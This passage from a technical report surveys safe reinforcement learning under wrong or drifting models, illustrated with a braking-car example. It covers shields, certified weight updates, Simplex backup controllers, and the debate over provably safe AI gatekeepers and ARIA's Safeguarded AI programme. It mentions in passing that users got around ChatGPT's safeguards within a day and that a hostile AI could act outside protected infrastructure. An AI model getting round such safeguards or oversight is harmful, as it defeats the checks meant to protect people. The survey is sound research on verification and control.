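| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Road, noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-dimensional road | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Noisy two-dimensional road | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle beside the path | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle in the path | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |

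The paper reports that SPICE had 73% fewer violations than the critic. That figure comes from the geometric mean of the per-task ratios, and two tasks, the mountain car and the obstacle beside the path, account for nearly all of the reduction. On the other six tasks with any violations, the critic had only about 9% more than SPICE by the same calculation. Across all tasks, SPICE had 4,607 violations in total, 44% fewer than the critic's 8,181.

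Some violations were unavoidable because SPICE has no model, and so no shield, until it has collected its first data, and others came from the approximation. On several tasks, looking further ahead increased violations rather than reducing them, because the approximation errors add up over the steps. With a long horizon, the shield sometimes found no action that was safe under the worst errors, the same problem as an empty list of actions in µlearning. SPICE then falls back on a simple backup controller, which cannot always keep the system safe.

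In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu avoid the restriction to a short horizon by learning a formula that a verification tool can handle over the whole task. Their method, VELM, searches for nonlinear formulas built from arithmetic operations, sines and cosines, rather than the linear differential equations that Fulton and Platzer's update searched for. It bases ε on the largest error on the recorded data and trains a neural policy on the resulting model.

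Verifying the neural policy directly would again produce loose intervals. VELM therefore trains a linear controller to imitate the policy. The controller's coefficients change at each time step, and VELM adjusts them until it can prove the controller safe under the learned model. The tool Flow* computes sets S₀, S₁, …, S_H that contain every state the linear controller could reach at each step, for any errors within ±ε.

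The neural policy's action at step t goes ahead if every next state it could lead to lies in one of the sets S₀ to S_{t+1}. Otherwise the linear controller acts. The proof is again by induction, since each state lies in a verified set and either action leads to another such state. As printed, the rule for the linear controller taking over picks the *last* set that contains the current state, which could be S_H, and no verified set follows S_H. Restricting the choice to the sets up to S_t repairs the proof.

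Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten tasks, including six from the SPICE experiments. They report that VELM took 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, and almost none after the initial, unshielded policy, but they show the counts only in graphs. On the cart-pole task, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, VELM's shield intervened in 12% of steps and SPICE's in 81%. A harder version increases the reward as the cart approaches the edge of its permitted track. VELM's most difficult task was a molecular network with seven variables that starts close to its unsafe region. The shield intervened in 49% of steps on that task, which kept violations near zero but lowered the reward.

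These results are much better than SPICE's, but the tasks suit the method. The search can find an almost exact model of a simulated pendulum because the pendulum follows a short formula with sines and cosines, whereas nobody has such a formula for a worn tyre on a wet road.

### Which environment the guarantee covers

Both papers prove safety for the learned model, then extend the result to the real environment by assuming that the real next state falls outside the model's error range with probability at most δ at every step. The system is then still safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.1%, this lower bound is 82% after 200 steps. Both papers also give an incorrect formula for how small δ must be. For a total risk of 1% over five steps, Wang and Zhu's version allows δ to be as high as 99%, while the theorem requires it to be at most about 0.2%.

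The assumption has to hold in every state, under every action, but the data come only from states the system has visited. Suppose engineers set VELM's ε to the largest model error they measure on 1,000 new transitions. Even if the next 200 transitions come from the same source, there is a 17% chance that at least one has an error above ε, because the largest of all 1,200 errors is equally likely to be any of them. In practice, the source changes as the learner changes its policy and visits new states. VELM also measures ε on the data to which it fitted the formula, where errors tend to be smaller than elsewhere.

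Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that SPICE offers a statistical guarantee and cannot rule out unsafe behaviour without a model given in advance. Both methods remove a second source of accidents, actions that are unsafe even according to the model, and the violation counts suggest that this prevents many accidents.

VELM also checks its model as it runs. If an observed state falls outside the predicted range, VELM fits a new formula, much as a failed model monitor refutes a candidate in µlearning. But µlearning's other candidates were already restricting the car when one was refuted. VELM has only one model at a time, so if that model is refuted, the shield has been relying on a wrong model and nothing else was protecting the system.

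Other researchers have strengthened the verification. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, keep the neural model and train policies that a verifier can prove safe on it for a limited number of steps. They lengthen the horizon gradually during training, reuse earlier verification results, and train separate controllers for different starting states. On five control problems, they verified horizons up to ten times as long as earlier methods had. Safety can therefore be proved on some neural models, but the proofs still concern the network's predictions, so they would hold just as well for the network that predicts a drop of 4 m/s at 30 m/s. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) instead computes a robot's reachable states from data, without a given model of the robot, and uses them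 in a safety layer around the learner.

### Updating the network that acts

A system may also have a neural policy that chooses its actions, and retraining that policy can make it dangerous even if the world and the system's model of it stay the same. When a network learns a new task, it often loses what it learned on an old one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A shield would block the resulting unsafe actions, but the policy would still be unsafe without the shield.

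Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region of weight settings that are all acceptable. Let θ stand for the weights and φ for a measure of error on the old task. They certify a region R around the current weights in which

average of φ(θ′) ≤ δ for every θ′ in R

Any training method may then propose new weights. If these fall outside R, the system replaces them with the nearest weights inside R. The guarantee holds for any new data, even data from an adversary.

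For example, suppose a policy has a single weight w and brakes a car whenever w·v² exceeds the gap, where v is the car's speed. The trained weight is 0.10, and the engineers require the car to brake at 20 m/s with 34 m left. Every w above 0.085 satisfies this, so they could certify the interval from 0.086 to 0.114. If later training on an empty road would push w down to 0.07, the update sets it to 0.086 instead, and the car still brakes as required.

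In a real network, each weight gets its own interval, and the intervals affect one another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues pass the intervals through the network to bound the worst error, and enlarge the region as far as that bound allows. The bounds get looser as the network gets deeper, and uncertainty in the early layers affects every later layer, so the early layers of a deep network may end up with almost no room to change.

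The error bound comes from a finite set of old examples, so the certificate also needs a statistical margin. With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.8 percentage points, so to guarantee 90% accuracy on the old task, every setting in the region must reach 94.8% on the examples. The examples have to be drawn independently from the old task, and the final check should use examples that were not used to choose the region. Otherwise the search could overfit the region to the examples used to check it.

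Making the region larger doesn't always make it more useful. In a test with handwritten digits, a network learned to recognise one pair of digits and then a second pair. When the researchers maximised the size of the region, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair, because the region had grown mostly in directions that didn't help with the new task. With a small sample of the future task, they could freeze 82.5% of the weights and leave the useful ones room to change, which raised accuracy to 73%. Without such a sample, the best result was 39%. All these figures varied widely between runs.

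In tests on photographs and on text tasks such as recognising hate speech, the method gave useful lower limits on old-task accuracy and often matched uncertified methods on the new task. However, the updates in those tests changed only a network's last layer. The certificates also guarantee only average accuracy, which is much weaker than a safety property. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% could still miss every pedestrian in a wheelchair if such images make up less than 5% of the data.

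#### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the average with a requirement on every relevant state. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a function that labels an action in a given state as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step, and safe otherwise. Every policy in the certified region must have a safe preferred action in each state where an unsafe action exists.

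A policy's preferred action can change abruptly as the weights change, which makes it hard to optimise. Anisimov and colleagues instead use the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability exceeds m/(m + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(m + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. The preferred action must then be safe. With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%. SafeAdapt certifies a region of weights in which every policy meets the threshold in every such state. After each training step, it moves any weight that has left its interval back to the edge.

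In the main test, an agent learns to cross a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole, then retrains on a lake with different holes. One competing method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task but doesn't forbid them. The table gives averages over ten runs. Critical states have at least one unsafe action.

| Policy | Critical states with a safe choice, old lake | Safe episodes, old lake | Reward, old lake | Reward, new lake |
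|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After ordinary retraining, the policy chose unsafe actions in only 12% of the critical states, but those states lay on its route, so nine in ten episodes ended in a hole. In a second game, where the agent must collect apples and avoid poisoned ones, the other methods made unsafe choices in 7% of critical states but never reached those states. SafeAdapt earned as much as ordinary retraining on both the old and the new task in that game. On larger lakes, it stayed safe on the old task, with a modest loss of reward on the new task in the 8 × 8 lake.

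The guarantee covers only the old lake, so the agent can still fall into the new lake's holes while learning. The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its preferred action. A learner usually picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so a policy just above the 75% threshold could pick an unsafe action almost a quarter of the time.

Anisimov and colleagues stress that they don't need a full model of the environment, but the labels contain the relevant part of one. If a hole moves, the certificate still holds for the old labels. One-step labels suit a lake where the agent can turn at any square. For a braking car, the labels would have to mark an action as unsafe if it leaves too little room to stop, as a controller monitor does. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving labels from a shield in future work, which would address this problem.

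### Camera images

The monitors so far take numbers such as speed and gap as given, but a system with a camera first has to obtain them from an image. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, by Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, the learner works directly with the whole image, while a separate, learned object detector only has to find the positions of the objects that appear in the safety proof. A controller verified in differential dynamic logic then uses these positions to determine which actions the learner may take. In the paper's benchmark problems, the method avoided all unsafe behaviour during training.

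The proof covers the controller but not the detector. The controller can allow for a bounded error in an obstacle's position, as with any other sensor, but no margin allows for a missed obstacle. Suppose the braking car is moving at 20 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle, with B = 6 m/s². It can still stop, but it must not accelerate. If the detector misses the obstacle in a single image, the monitor may let the car accelerate for half a second. The car is then moving at 21 m/s with 29.75 m left, and it needs 36.75 m to stop.

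A model monitor could detect that the obstacle had vanished, since stationary objects never disappear in the model. The car could then keep the obstacle's last detected position in memory and brake. This doesn't work if the detector never registered the obstacle. A statistical limit based on past errors, as in *Pixels to Proofs*, can cover such misses only to the extent that those errors include similar ones.

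### World models

More recent systems often learn every step from observations to predicted consequences, using a predictor called a *world model*. In one family, which includes Dreamer, a network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. The system then trains a policy on these predicted sequences. DayDreamer has applied this approach to physical robots. Even if the policy no longer uses the world model in operation, it can still carry over the model's errors.

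Wang and colleagues survey 163 works and conclude that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that such a system is safe. They follow an error through six stages: observation, memory, prediction, planning, action, and feedback into later learning. In their example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. Its internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A delay then leaves the robot too little time to stop. A verifier that started from the robot's internal state would find nothing wrong with the plan.

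Some world models make predictions that are easier to use in a proof. OccWorld, for example, predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied, so a program can check a planned path against them. But such models still depend on detection and tracking, and can miss rare or hidden objects. Models that generate realistic video are easier for people to inspect, though the video may look convincing and still show the wrong physics. Using one learned model to test another helps only if the two are sufficiently independent, since shared training data can lead both to make the same errors.

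More accurate reward prediction would not solve another problem with the internal state. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in information needed to choose a safe action. On an open road, a car may earn the same reward whether the surface is wet or dry, so training a model to predict reward on such roads does not require its internal state to preserve the difference. If an obstacle then appears, the safe action depends on whether B is 4 or 8, but the internal state no longer contains the information from the camera image that showed a wet road.

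## When the true environment is missing from the candidate set

A car whose internal state no longer contains the wet road will plan as if all roads were dry. Its actions may be safe under every model it is still considering but unsafe in reality. The guarantees in the previous sections exclude this case by assumption. µlearning needs an accurate model among its candidates, set-membership learning needs the true parameters in its initial range, and the Bayesian harm bound needs a positive prior probability for the true theory.

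### How the accurate model goes missing

The designers may not have included the true environment among the candidates. Suppose the candidates are again B = 4, 6 and 8 m/s², but the real brakes deliver 5. With exact sensors, the car detects the mismatch after braking for half a second from 20 m/s, because its speed of 17.5 m/s contradicts all three models. With a noisy speedometer, it may not. If each reading can be off by up to 0.3 m/s, the car might read 20.1 and then 17.4 m/s, a drop of 2.7. The monitor for B = 4 accepts drops of up to 2.6 and the one for B = 8 accepts drops from 3.4, so only B = 6 survives. The car has 42.6 m left and is allowed to accelerate. After accelerating, it needs 34.2 m to stop but has only 33.6 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s.

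The car may also discard the accurate model by mistake, after a false alarm or a reading outside the sensor's error limit. Or it may correctly discard a model that later becomes the accurate one because the world changes.

Sometimes the first sign of an error in the model is the accident itself. A corroded brake line can work normally until it bursts during an emergency stop. If the designers left that possibility out of the model, no monitor can detect the problem in time, because nothing deviates from the model before the line bursts, so only precautions taken in advance can help.

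According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), a system stays safe even without the true model if, for every state and action, the worst outcome its model allows is at least as dangerous as the real one. The car with B = 5 meets this condition as long as B = 4 is feasible. But in a lane change, lower friction isn't always worse, so the designers may not know which candidate is the pessimistic one.

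*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that better calibration cannot make a system account for a hazard that is missing from its hypotheses. For example, a car whose model includes only dry and wet roads can learn exactly how common each is and still be unprepared for ice.

### Brakes that fade after the car has tested them

In the earlier example, the car brakes from 20 m/s, measures 17 m/s with 42.75 m left, and correctly discards B = 4 and B = 8. Under B = 6 it is allowed to accelerate, and half a second later it is moving at 18 m/s with 34 m left. If B is still 6, it needs 27 m to stop. If the brakes have since faded to 4, it needs 40.5 m, so it can no longer avoid a crash.

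As with the weak brakes earlier, the model monitor gives no warning while the car accelerates. The car then brakes for another half second and measures 16 m/s, but the model with B = 6 predicts 15 m/s. This refutes the last remaining model, but the car has 25.5 m left and needs 32 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). If it had kept braking at 17 m/s instead of accelerating, it would have stopped with 6.6 m to spare, even on faded brakes.

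This crash is consistent with the safety theorem for µlearning because Fulton and Platzer define the environment as a fixed mapping from states and actions to next states. A car with fading brakes can respond differently to the same command at the same speed and distance. No fixed mapping describes it unless the state also includes whatever has changed, such as brake temperature. The car would then need a way to measure that temperature and a model of how B depends on it.

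### Keeping the stricter models, or bringing them back

One response is for the designers to start with a larger set, built using the chains of model updates that Fulton and Platzer propose. For the fading brakes, an update could produce a model in which B may drop from 6 to 4 at any time, and the safety theorem would then cover the car.

However, this new model makes the same predictions as B = 6 until the brakes fade, so measurements taken before then cannot refute it. The designers have restored the guarantee, but the car must drive as if B were 4, just as it did with the broad candidate that allowed any B from 4 to 8. Each harsher possibility they add makes the car even more cautious.

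Bringing back discarded models, as Fulton and Platzer do between subtasks, has a similar drawback. A restored model is useful only if the car still satisfies its invariant. At 17 m/s with 42.75 m left, the car could restore B = 4, which requires 36.1 m. If it accelerated first, it could not, because it would need 40.5 m and have only 34 m. A car that may have to restore B = 4 at any moment must always leave room for it, so it cannot accelerate here.

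Restoring the models only at set times, for example whenever the car has stopped, lets the car use what it has learned in between. It also limits the damage from mistakenly discarding the accurate model, since that model is eventually restored. But the guarantee then covers only changes that happen at the set times, so it doesn't cover these brakes, which fade in between.

### Limiting how fast the world may change

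The car can do better if the engineers know how quickly B can change. Lorenzen and colleagues use such a limit when they widen their parameter set after each measurement. Suppose B is 6 at the moment the car starts to accelerate and can never fall below 4. The distance it may need after half a second of acceleration then depends on the fastest possible fade:

| Fastest fade (m/s² per second) | Distance needed to stop | May the car accelerate? |
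|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 m | yes |
| 0.5 | 31.5 m | yes |
| 1 | 36.2 m | no |
| no limit | 40.5 m | no |

The car will have 34 m, so it can safely use its measurement if the brakes fade by at most 0.5 m/s² per second. The safety guarantee now depends on that limit, which may be reasonable for brakes that heat up gradually, but not for a car that drives from dry asphalt onto ice.

Two papers from 2026 describe the same limitation for learners. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* notes that a learner may temporarily violate its safety limits when the environment changes faster than it can adapt. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* handles gradual drift by limiting how much the learned model may change per update and tightening the safety limits according to the remaining uncertainty. Under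 the paper's assumptions, the controller always has a safe plan. The tightening has to cover the model's error while it catches up, so faster drift requires tighter limits.

Many older methods for changing environments come with theorems that limit *regret*, the reward a learner loses compared with the best it could have done. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) describes methods of this kind that assume a limit on how much the environment changes in total or learn only from a sliding window of recent data. Limiting regret doesn't guarantee safety, because a learner with low regret over a year may still have crashed once.

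*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested methods for safe learning, methods for continual learning and combinations of the two in three simulated environments whose dynamics change. The methods generally could not both stay within the safety limits and remember what they had learned before. This matters for the car because its brakes get stronger again as they cool. A policy that adapts to weak brakes but forgets how to drive with strong ones has to relearn each time the brakes recover, and may break its safety limits while relearning.

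### Detecting that no model fits

With exact measurements, an empty feasible set shows that every candidate is wrong, but the evidence builds up gradually when outcomes are noisy or random. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes a monitor that runs a statistical test for as long as the system operates. It tests the hypothesis that the real environment lies in a set of models, such as a Markov decision process with an interval for each probability, and raises an alarm when the data contradict the entire set.

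A simple test of this kind can use the earlier interval of 0.83 to 0.97 for the probability that a brake command slows the car. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.60/0.83 = 0.72 each time the brakes respond and by 0.40/0.17 = 2.35 each time they don't. If the true probability lies in the interval, the score does not rise on average, so an alarm that goes off at 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole drive. If the true probability has fallen to 0.6, the alarm goes off after roughly 30 brake commands.

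A car 34 m from an obstacle can't wait 30 attempts for a monitor to detect an error. The paper gives slow detection as a reason to look beyond existing monitors, which can be late when the errors are systematic but small in each step, or when a learner visits each state only a few times. But any test that has to accumulate evidence is better suited to slow wear over many trips than to a sudden loss of grip.

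A wrong model can also fit the data. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on machine learning in physics, describes models that pass overall goodness-of-fit tests because errors in different parts of the model compensate for each other. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 5 m/s², but it has only braked while climbing a slope of about 10%, where gravity adds about 1 m/s². Every measurement then fits B = 6, and the error shows up only when the car brakes on a flatter road.

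*Trust-Calibrated Certified Repair for Physics-Constrained Decisions under Localized Model Misspecification* (2026) describes *false safety*, in which a decision respects every limit in the estimated model but violates a real one. Rechecking the decision against the same model cannot reveal the violation. For systems such as power grids, the paper proposes using operating data to find which components the model describes wrongly, then correcting the model and adding safety margins. The method assumes that the error affects only a few components from a known list.

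### A verified backup controller

The *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001, lets engineers use a high-performance controller they cannot verify. That controller runs the system until the system approaches the edge of the region in which a simple, verified controller can keep it safe. A decision module then switches to the verified controller. It can switch back later, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original purpose was to test new controllers on critical systems and update them during operation. Flight control systems and spacecraft now use the same pattern.

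The guarantee holds whatever the high-performance controller does, so the learner's model of the world can be completely wrong. But the backup and the switching rule also need a model. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that most methods for constructing safe controllers rely on assumptions about the system's dynamics. For the car, the backup is braking, and someone has to choose a value B for the strength of the brakes. If the decision module uses B = 6, it allows the acceleration at 17 m/s and switches too late. If it uses B = 4, it forbids the acceleration and keeps the car safe, with the same loss of performance as never discarding B = 4.

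Still, Simplex needs a much smaller model than µlearning does. The car's designers need only pessimistic bounds on how far and how fast it can go in one control cycle and how hard it will brake afterwards, not an exact prediction of every motion.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce excess caution. They observe that the high-performance controller has only as much freedom as the backup's certified region allows. Their system therefore has several backup controllers, calculates safe regions for the current context, and can switch between backups during a recovery. In tests, it kept a mobile robot safe when the researchers introduced faults, and it shielded a controller trained to imitate examples.

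A second backup helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the car has an electric motor that can slow it by a further 2 m/s². If the brakes have faded, the brakes and motor together slow the car at 6 m/s² and stop it from 18 m/s in 27 m, so it avoids the obstacle. But if the brakes are weak because the road is wet, the motor adds little, since it acts through the same tyres. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly argues that identical copies of a software component share its design errors, so redundancy should use different algorithms or sensors.

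*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* proposes checking, before each action, whether the observations are recent enough, whether the model applies, and whether a backup is still feasible. The last check would have to come before the car accelerates and would use some value of B.

### Acting without a proof

Once the feasible set is empty, the only model left is the unverified one that Fulton and Platzer allow as a last resort. As in speculative control, it carries no guarantee.

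The basic µlearning algorithm lists the actions that are safe under every remaining model, and it has no separate rule for when no models remain. Every action then meets the condition, so the learner may choose any of them. The fading car reaches this point while travelling at 16 m/s, 25.5 m from the obstacle. If it keeps braking, it hits the obstacle at 7.2 m/s. If it accelerates for half a second before braking again, it hits at 12.3 m/s (44 km/h), with almost three times the energy.

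Designers should therefore choose the last resort in advance instead of leaving it to the learner. For a car in front of an obstacle, the last resort is usually to brake hard. Designers cannot prove that braking prevents every crash, but it makes many crashes less severe. The choice is harder for an aircraft, which cannot simply stop.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers can at least list many of the ways brakes fail. Some researchers want similar guarantees for far more general AI systems, whose environments include people, the economy and other software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification in that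 model. The AI system can remain a black box.

They argue that testing cannot provide such assurance. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They contrast this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for using models, though bridge engineers also rely on generous safety margins and inspections.

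Their definition requires the world model to cover *all* potential future effects that bear on the specification, if feasible by allowing for more than can really happen. This is the assumption that the candidate set contains the truth, extended to everything a general-purpose system might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
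|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

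Level 5 would eliminate the problem of missing models, but few useful specifications hold in every world. A controller can satisfy "never command more than 6 m/s²" in any world, but not "never hit an obstacle". Tegmark gives an example of the easier kind of specification in *Provably Safe AI*. His team turned a neural network that had learned addition into an ordinary program and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. He also argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. But a bound on harm concerns outcomes in the world, so it needs a world model.

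Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. A large enough set would include how people actually behave, but it could make the system so cautious that it could hardly act.

They also expect the world to change. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety estimates. Because powerful AI will itself create new situations, they recommend assuming that conditions will shift, and they want to be able to check the world model while the system runs.

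#### Is the world too complex to model?

One of several answers Dalrymple and colleagues give to this objection is to include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, by the same calculation as for SPICE and VELM. For 99% safety over a million steps, ε must be about one in a hundred million. Someone still has to justify the value of ε. Thousands of normal stops would suggest that ε is tiny for the model B = 6, but no one could predict from them when the brakes would fade.

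Another answer is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because a system may predict well enough to achieve its own goal without predicting the side effects that a safety proof has to cover. Its knowledge may also exist only in a form that no verifier can use.

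Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is an advantage because engineers can inspect and monitor an explicit assumption, but the assumption may still be false.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this approach will not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. His central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but only to prove that the program was free of certain internal errors, not that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even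 perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

Dickson also considers the most serious threats too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention checking whether a synthesized DNA sequence could be harmful. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, someone would have to measure the body's initial state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, agrees about the biology, saying that such proposals call for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

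Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but to help much less with models and measurements, at least until AI is far beyond human level, when the help would come too late. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design. Somebody would have to keep inspecting the hardware, which a user of an online chatbot cannot do.

One commenter on the post replies that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than his opponents make. His opponents want, for example, a synthesizer that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of bodies. This correction is fair, but the list has the same weakness as a candidate set, because the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dickson also writes as if supporters mostly promise a failure rate of zero, although *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*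 explicitly allows probability bounds in its definition.

Omohundro, who wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems with Tegmark, replies in the comments that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He adds that the fundamental physics of everyday life is completely known. Another commenter objects that people cannot derive even the freezing of water from fundamental physics without repeatedly consulting experiments. Both could be right, because complete laws would make an accurate model possible in principle, but an engineer needs a model that a computer can evaluate.

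The strongest objection in that discussion concerns software alone. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as specified on any input, but it is much harder to prove that a series of ordinary requests from the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. That proof would need a model of every system the program might affect. In reply to a different question, Omohundro describes the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure such as cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI. The commenter who asked agrees this could be useful but points out that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

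### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas in this report. It runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

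Dalrymple has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. The programme moved the money to open-source tools with which AI agents can write models and proofs and people can check them. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon provide many of the necessary abilities without the project. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

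Its first application is now cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit assumptions about the attacker. A separate team then attacks each system. ARIA has some evidence that this can work, because formally verified software in an earlier American programme withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter.

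Software is also an easier place to start because developers can know a program's code exactly, whereas nobody knows a road or a human body that well. ARIA gives other reasons for choosing software, namely the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks and faster feedback. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

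ARIA's work still covers physical systems. It lists 22 theory projects meant to produce languages that can express several kinds of uncertainty in world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann's plans include checking at run time whether observations still fit the mathematical model of the environment. For physical systems, she describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate covering the combination. She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the remaining risk will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.
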